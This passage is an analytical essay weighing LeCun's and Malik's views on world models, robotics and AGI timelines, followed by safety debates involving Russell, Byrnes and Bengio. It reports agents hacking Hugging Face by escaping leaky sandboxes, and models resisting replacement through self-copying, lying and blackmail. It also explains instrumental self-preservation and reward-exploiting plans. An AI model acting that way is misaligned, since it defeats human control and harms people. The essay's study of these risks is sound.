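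The whole-body model has also led to work that combines the two approaches. *Lifting Ego World Models for Planning and Control*, by Wang, Darrell and colleagues, adds a policy that turns a waypoint into joint movements, so the planner only has to choose waypoints. This seems more sensible than having a planner work out every joint movement, and it gives the reactive policy a target.

### Robots without a JEPA

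LeCun's announcement that VLAs are dead went well beyond the evidence. V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, but Octo dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the VLAs of 2026. Several VLAs did struggle when objects moved or the instructions changed, as Lorica (2026) notes in *I changed my mind about world models*, but Lorica still thinks a VLA might be the best choice for some manipulation skills.

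Video generators are a more serious challenge because they use the method LeCun rejects. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with a video generator, trained it on thousands of hours of robot and human video, and attached a network that outputs actions. One version generates a video of the next few moments, then works out which actions would produce it. It succeeded in 97.8% of trials on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several steps, compared with 68.4% before the additional video training and related changes. The researchers also show a real two-armed robot toasting bread and finishing a small Rubik's cube. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that generative prediction doesn't work for video.

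Another experiment by Yu and colleagues gives some support to LeCun's distinction between video generation and world models. They gave a model an action and tested whether its prediction matched the correct one of 16 possible outcomes. A model that had seen only demonstrations got 21.1% right, where guessing would get about 6%. After training on what happens when a robot does something different from the demonstration, it got 71.3%. A model can evidently learn what successful work looks like without learning what a different action would have done, and planning depends on knowing the latter. But the improvement came from more varied data, and the model still generated video.

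Coding agents don't use a learned world model. Lorica describes work by the roboticist Ken Goldberg's group in which agents built on language-trained models write a robot's control program from ready-made modules for seeing, grasping and planning movements. The agents test the program in a simulator and fix whatever fails. In one test, a model used a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar to build the simulation itself in an existing physics engine. The company Ambi Robotics had agents analyze 500 events from its warehouse robots, and they produced three possible fixes in about ten hours. Two slowed the robots down. The third added 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi says it installed that fix on 30% of its US fleet.

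This counts against LeCun's view that LLMs are helpless in the physical world. An LLM that can write a simulator doesn't need to have learned physics from video, at least for a narrow industrial task. But this doesn't refute his case for world models in general, since a physics engine is a world model. It doesn't refute Malik's case either. In one of the ink-wiping trials, the robot pushed the bar over because the video gave no reliable indication of the bar's mass. A robot with a sense of touch could have gauged the mass by pushing gently.

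Lorica concludes that companies developing learned world models must now show what these models add to a general-purpose AI model, ordinary robot software and a physics engine. AMI Labs is one of those companies, but the results above don't settle the question for it, since V-JEPA 2-AC came from Meta and LeCun's co-authors on ID-WM were at NYU and Meta. LeBrun estimated in February that the first usable results would take about a year, so it is still slightly early to fault the company for not having a product.

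## How soon, and how dangerous

### Malik's wild guess

In 2020 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Malik whether anyone would ever build a machine with human-level intelligence. Malik said yes in principle, but not in the next 20 years, and called this "a wild guess". He also described fears of AGI in 10 or 20 years as "really unwarranted", because they assumed unrealistically fast progress.

He was cautious partly because of what he calls the fallacy of the successful first step. In many vision problems, he said, you can get 50% of the way to a solution in a minute and 90% in a day, but 99% may take five years and 99.99% may not come in your lifetime. He was pessimistic about fully autonomous driving in the near future because perhaps one case in 10,000 requires sophisticated reasoning. That forecast has held up fairly well. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but only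 within set areas.

Malik also borrowed Donald Rumsfeld's distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns. He had a sense of which problems remained in vision and robotics, but he thought language understanding and high-level cognition also involved problems that nobody had identified yet, which made it very hard to set a date.

After 2020, language advanced fastest. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and by 2026 AI was proving famous theorems while robot arms still dropped cups. Malik had allowed for pleasant surprises, and said that the success of deep learning had already been one. But if the area he understood least has advanced most, and he could already name many of the remaining problems in 2020, he has some reason to shorten his guess. He could object that LLMs still don't understand language, because their language isn't grounded.

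Malik does not appear to have given a forecast since his 2020 guess, which may no longer be his view. The summary of his 2023 lecture from Berkeley Talks is about how animals and robots learn to see and move. A listener's notes on his Robot Brains podcast interview are about how children develop, and his June 2026 post on VLAs was about touch and force.

### LeCun's dates

LeCun has made many forecasts, and they don't all agree.

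- March 2024: He told Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more.
- Late 2024: He wrote on social media that it would take several years if not a decade, and that this was close to the estimate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- January 2025: At Davos, he predicted that a new kind of architecture would displace LLMs within three to five years.
- February 2026: At the India AI Impact Summit, he said machines would surpass humans across the board "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine", according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026).
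- 1 April 2026: He told his audience at Brown that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it, as Brown University reported.

The Davos forecast is about when a better method will replace LLMs, and the Brown forecast is mostly about when such a method will prove itself. He is fairly optimistic about both. His dates for human-level AI are later and vaguer. He was 65 when he said "possibly not in mine", so the remark fits almost any date from the 2030s onwards. At the RAISE summit in July, as Dina reported, he repeated that LLMs will not reach real intelligence, but that claim doesn't imply a date for human-level AI.

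Between late 2024 and early 2026 his estimate for human-level AI seems to have moved later, even though AI was improving quickly. It is hard to say what evidence would have caused this, and he may have been speaking loosely.

Other forecasts have moved sharply toward earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Shortly before LeCun spoke in India, Altman suggested that early superintelligence could be a few years away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

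LeCun's main argument against such forecasts is historical. He said in India that after each new paradigm in AI, people claimed that the smartest entity on the planet would be a computer within ten years, and that they had been wrong four or five times in 70 years. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it supports a smaller conclusion than he draws. A simple rule for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of success on the next try at

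(s + 1) / (n + 2),

after s successes in n tries. With no successes in five tries, that is 1/7, or about 14%. The rule ignores everything that distinguishes the AI of 2026 from that of 1960, so nobody should take the figure as a forecast. But even on a record of unbroken failure, it leaves a chance of human-level AI within ten years that is too large to dismiss.

He also rejects the idea that the economy will take off at a single point. He cited economists who expect AI to raise productivity by around 0.6% a year, which compounds to only about 6% over a decade.

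### Does needing a new paradigm buy time?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI, but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. His figures match the formula

P(new paradigm within x years) = x / (t + x).

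The transformer dates from 2017, nine years ago, which gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of one within about five years. He adds that going from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years mostly because developers had to scale up, and that laboratories now have enough computing power to scale a new design quickly.

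The result depends heavily on the choice of landmark. Alexander's list of discoveries includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, from 1967. If AGI needs a change that large, t = 59 and the 25% point is about 20 years away. LeCun can't easily argue for this longer estimate, though, because he expects the successor to LLMs to use deep learning too. He hopes to be on a good path within five years, which is close to Alexander's estimate.

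LeCun needs a reason to expect a long delay between finding the right approach and achieving its goal. The shortage of robot data might be one, since more computing power alone wouldn't fix it.

Alexander also argues that if LLMs stop improving, laboratories will try the alternatives they already have, find one that works within months, and continue from where LLMs left off, so current LLM trends would remain the best guide to the future. This is the weaker part of his case. No one has a record of how JEPAs improve with scale comparable to the one for LLMs, so a breakthrough could be harder to foresee than the next LLM. Years of safety tests on LLMs might also tell developers little about a machine that plans differently.

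### Two kinds of calm

After Malik dismissed near-term fears of AGI, Fridman said that some very smart people worry about existential threats, and asked whether AI might harm society in ways we don't yet understand. Malik answered that "we need to be worried about AI today". He mentioned software that selects job applicants unfairly and the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which he called the work of "a very dumb intelligence".

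He had discussed medical diagnosis a few minutes earlier. If a program had learned from American men in their thirties and forties, its advice might not apply to him. He would want to know how reliable the answer was, though he was willing to accept systems whose internal workings nobody can explain if they perform well. He saw safety as a continuous duty for engineers, not as something that "will suddenly happen on some day in 2079" and need "some clever trick".

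In his most recent statement, an October 2026 interview with *Fortune*, LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction. Forlini reports that his phrase "zero concerns" referred to a recent series of incidents with AI agents, although the headline applies it to extinction. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without human direction. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", saying that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

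He blamed many laboratories' poor grasp of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". The failure was preventable, but that is little comfort because nobody prevented it. If laboratories can't build a secure sandbox for today's agents, there is reason to worry about how they will contain more capable ones.

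The hack also shows that a system can do damage without a body or a good model of the physical world. LeCun had come close to saying this at Brown, where he warned that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". He can hold both views, since an agent can be dangerous without threatening the whole species.

Elsewhere in the interview, LeCun called effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on AI risk, "super toxic", and called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded". Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, notes that Amodei denies being an adherent of the movement. LeCun also said that many people in AI safety have an agenda. Even if he is right, we can't judge their arguments by their motives, just as we can't reject his because he has a stake in AMI Labs.

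Malik and LeCun both consider fears of imminent AGI misplaced. Malik's known objection is only about timing, and he has not publicly explained why AGI would be safe if it came sooner than he guessed. LeCun has further arguments that would still apply if human-level AI arrived next year. Malik has not publicly said whether he accepts them.

### Does a machine need a wish to dominate?

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance. Evolution gave humans both, but a machine would have the drive only if someone built it in.

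Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't deliver coffee once it is off. Self-preservation is then a subgoal of fetching coffee and requires no instinct. The same reasoning applies to gaining money, information or control, which help with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

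In a public Facebook exchange in October 2019, LeCun replied to Russell that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on. He thought only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, or omit a way to add new ones when it misbehaved.

That reply works well for coffee but less well for long tasks, such as running a company, where the machine's reason to stay switched on could last for years. Adding a safeguard after a failure also helps only if people survive the failure and the machine lets them make the change. LeCun's account of the Hugging Face hack fits Russell's worry fairly well, since an agent can do harm while doing what someone asked, without any wish to dominate.

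### Guardrails inside the objective

LeCun's most detailed argument for safety comes from his proposed design, which he calls objective-driven AI. In LeCun (2023), a set of July 2023 slides, a cost module computes the machine's "discomfort", and an actor uses the world model to search for the best sequence of actions. Guardrails are extra terms in the cost. In simplified form, the machine chooses actions to minimize

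C + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T),

where C is the cost of doing the task badly or slowly, and G is a penalty for danger in each predicted state.

Suppose a robot is carrying hot coffee across a room. The direct route takes 10 seconds but passes close to a toddler, which adds a penalty of 1,000. A detour takes 25 seconds and carries no penalty. If C is the time in seconds, the robot compares 1,010 with 25 and takes the detour. LeCun's machine would apply guardrails like this penalty every time it planned. An LLM's developers can train it to avoid harmful answers, but an unusual prompt may get around that training.

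That advantage depends on accurate predictions and a good definition of danger. If the world model fails to predict that the toddler will crawl into the robot's path, the direct route will have the lowest penalty, 10, and the planner will choose it. Bad predictions can already cause JEPA planners to make this kind of mistake.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that defining danger is harder still. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. LeCun's 2022 paper gives the machine an "intrinsic cost" that training can't alter, and suggests it might include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out that each of these gives the machine a reason to seek control. A robot built to avoid a low battery, for instance, has a reason to make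 sure nobody can refuse to recharge it.

The paper also suggests social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise and disliking their pain, but doesn't explain how to program them. Byrnes tries to supply a method. People would score video frames for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot, and engineers would train a network on the scores and then freeze it inside the cost module. The robot could then earn an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

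Byrnes argues that the frozen network will misjudge some situations unlike its training examples, and that a planner searching for low costs tends to find them, though he doesn't claim that a robot would choose this particular plan. LeCun also proposes a trainable critic that estimates future costs, and it can make the same kind of mistake. Making the cost immutable stops the machine from rewriting its guardrails but preserves any mistake in them. In the paper's design, another module, the configurator, can adjust the cost for different tasks, so even a perfect guardrail would need protection from that module.

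Byrnes accepts that a solution probably exists, since human brains sometimes produce kindness, but he thinks developers should find it before they build the rest of the machine. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to his post, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet his objection. LeCun doesn't appear to have answered the objection in detail. His 2019 reply to Russell suggests that he would add guardrails as problems appeared, much as engineers improve other machines, but Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows what the most important guardrails should be.

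### Bengio's world model without an actor

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also wants world models, but without the part that acts. Both men spoke at a workshop in Montreal on 5 February 2026. According to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), Bengio said that when told they would be replaced, about 80% of advanced reasoning models tried to preserve themselves by copying their code, lying or blackmailing people. He traced such hidden goals to training on human writing and later on human approval.

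This evidence weakens LeCun's position less than it first seems to, because he could reply that LLMs pick up self-preservation by imitating people and that a JEPA trained on video would not. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on imitation, and it applies directly to a planner with a goal.

Bengio's proposal, "Scientist AI", is a predictor with no goals of its own. Its training would reward it only for matching observed data, never for what happens after people read its predictions, which rules out learning by trial and error. Developers would also rewrite the data so that every statement was true. "The earth is flat" would become "Author A wrote that the earth is flat". To check for hidden goals, Bengio would measure

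P(goal achieved | predictor deployed) − P(goal achieved | no prediction).

A large difference would suggest that the predictor was steering events. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen by accident, because achieving a goal usually takes many coordinated actions. If each of 100 moves in a game of Go had a 1% chance of being right by luck, the chance of getting them all right would be 10⁻²⁰⁰.

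A predictor alone can't clear the table in LeCun's dinner example, and anyone who obtained one could attach a planner to it. Bengio intends the predictor partly as a safe component for systems that do act. It could estimate how likely a robot's plan was to hurt someone, which would supply the guardrail G that LeCun leaves largely undefined. The planner would then be searching for plans that the predictor wrongly rated as safe, so Byrnes's problem would remain, though a predictor that also output its uncertainty might make such plans easier to catch.
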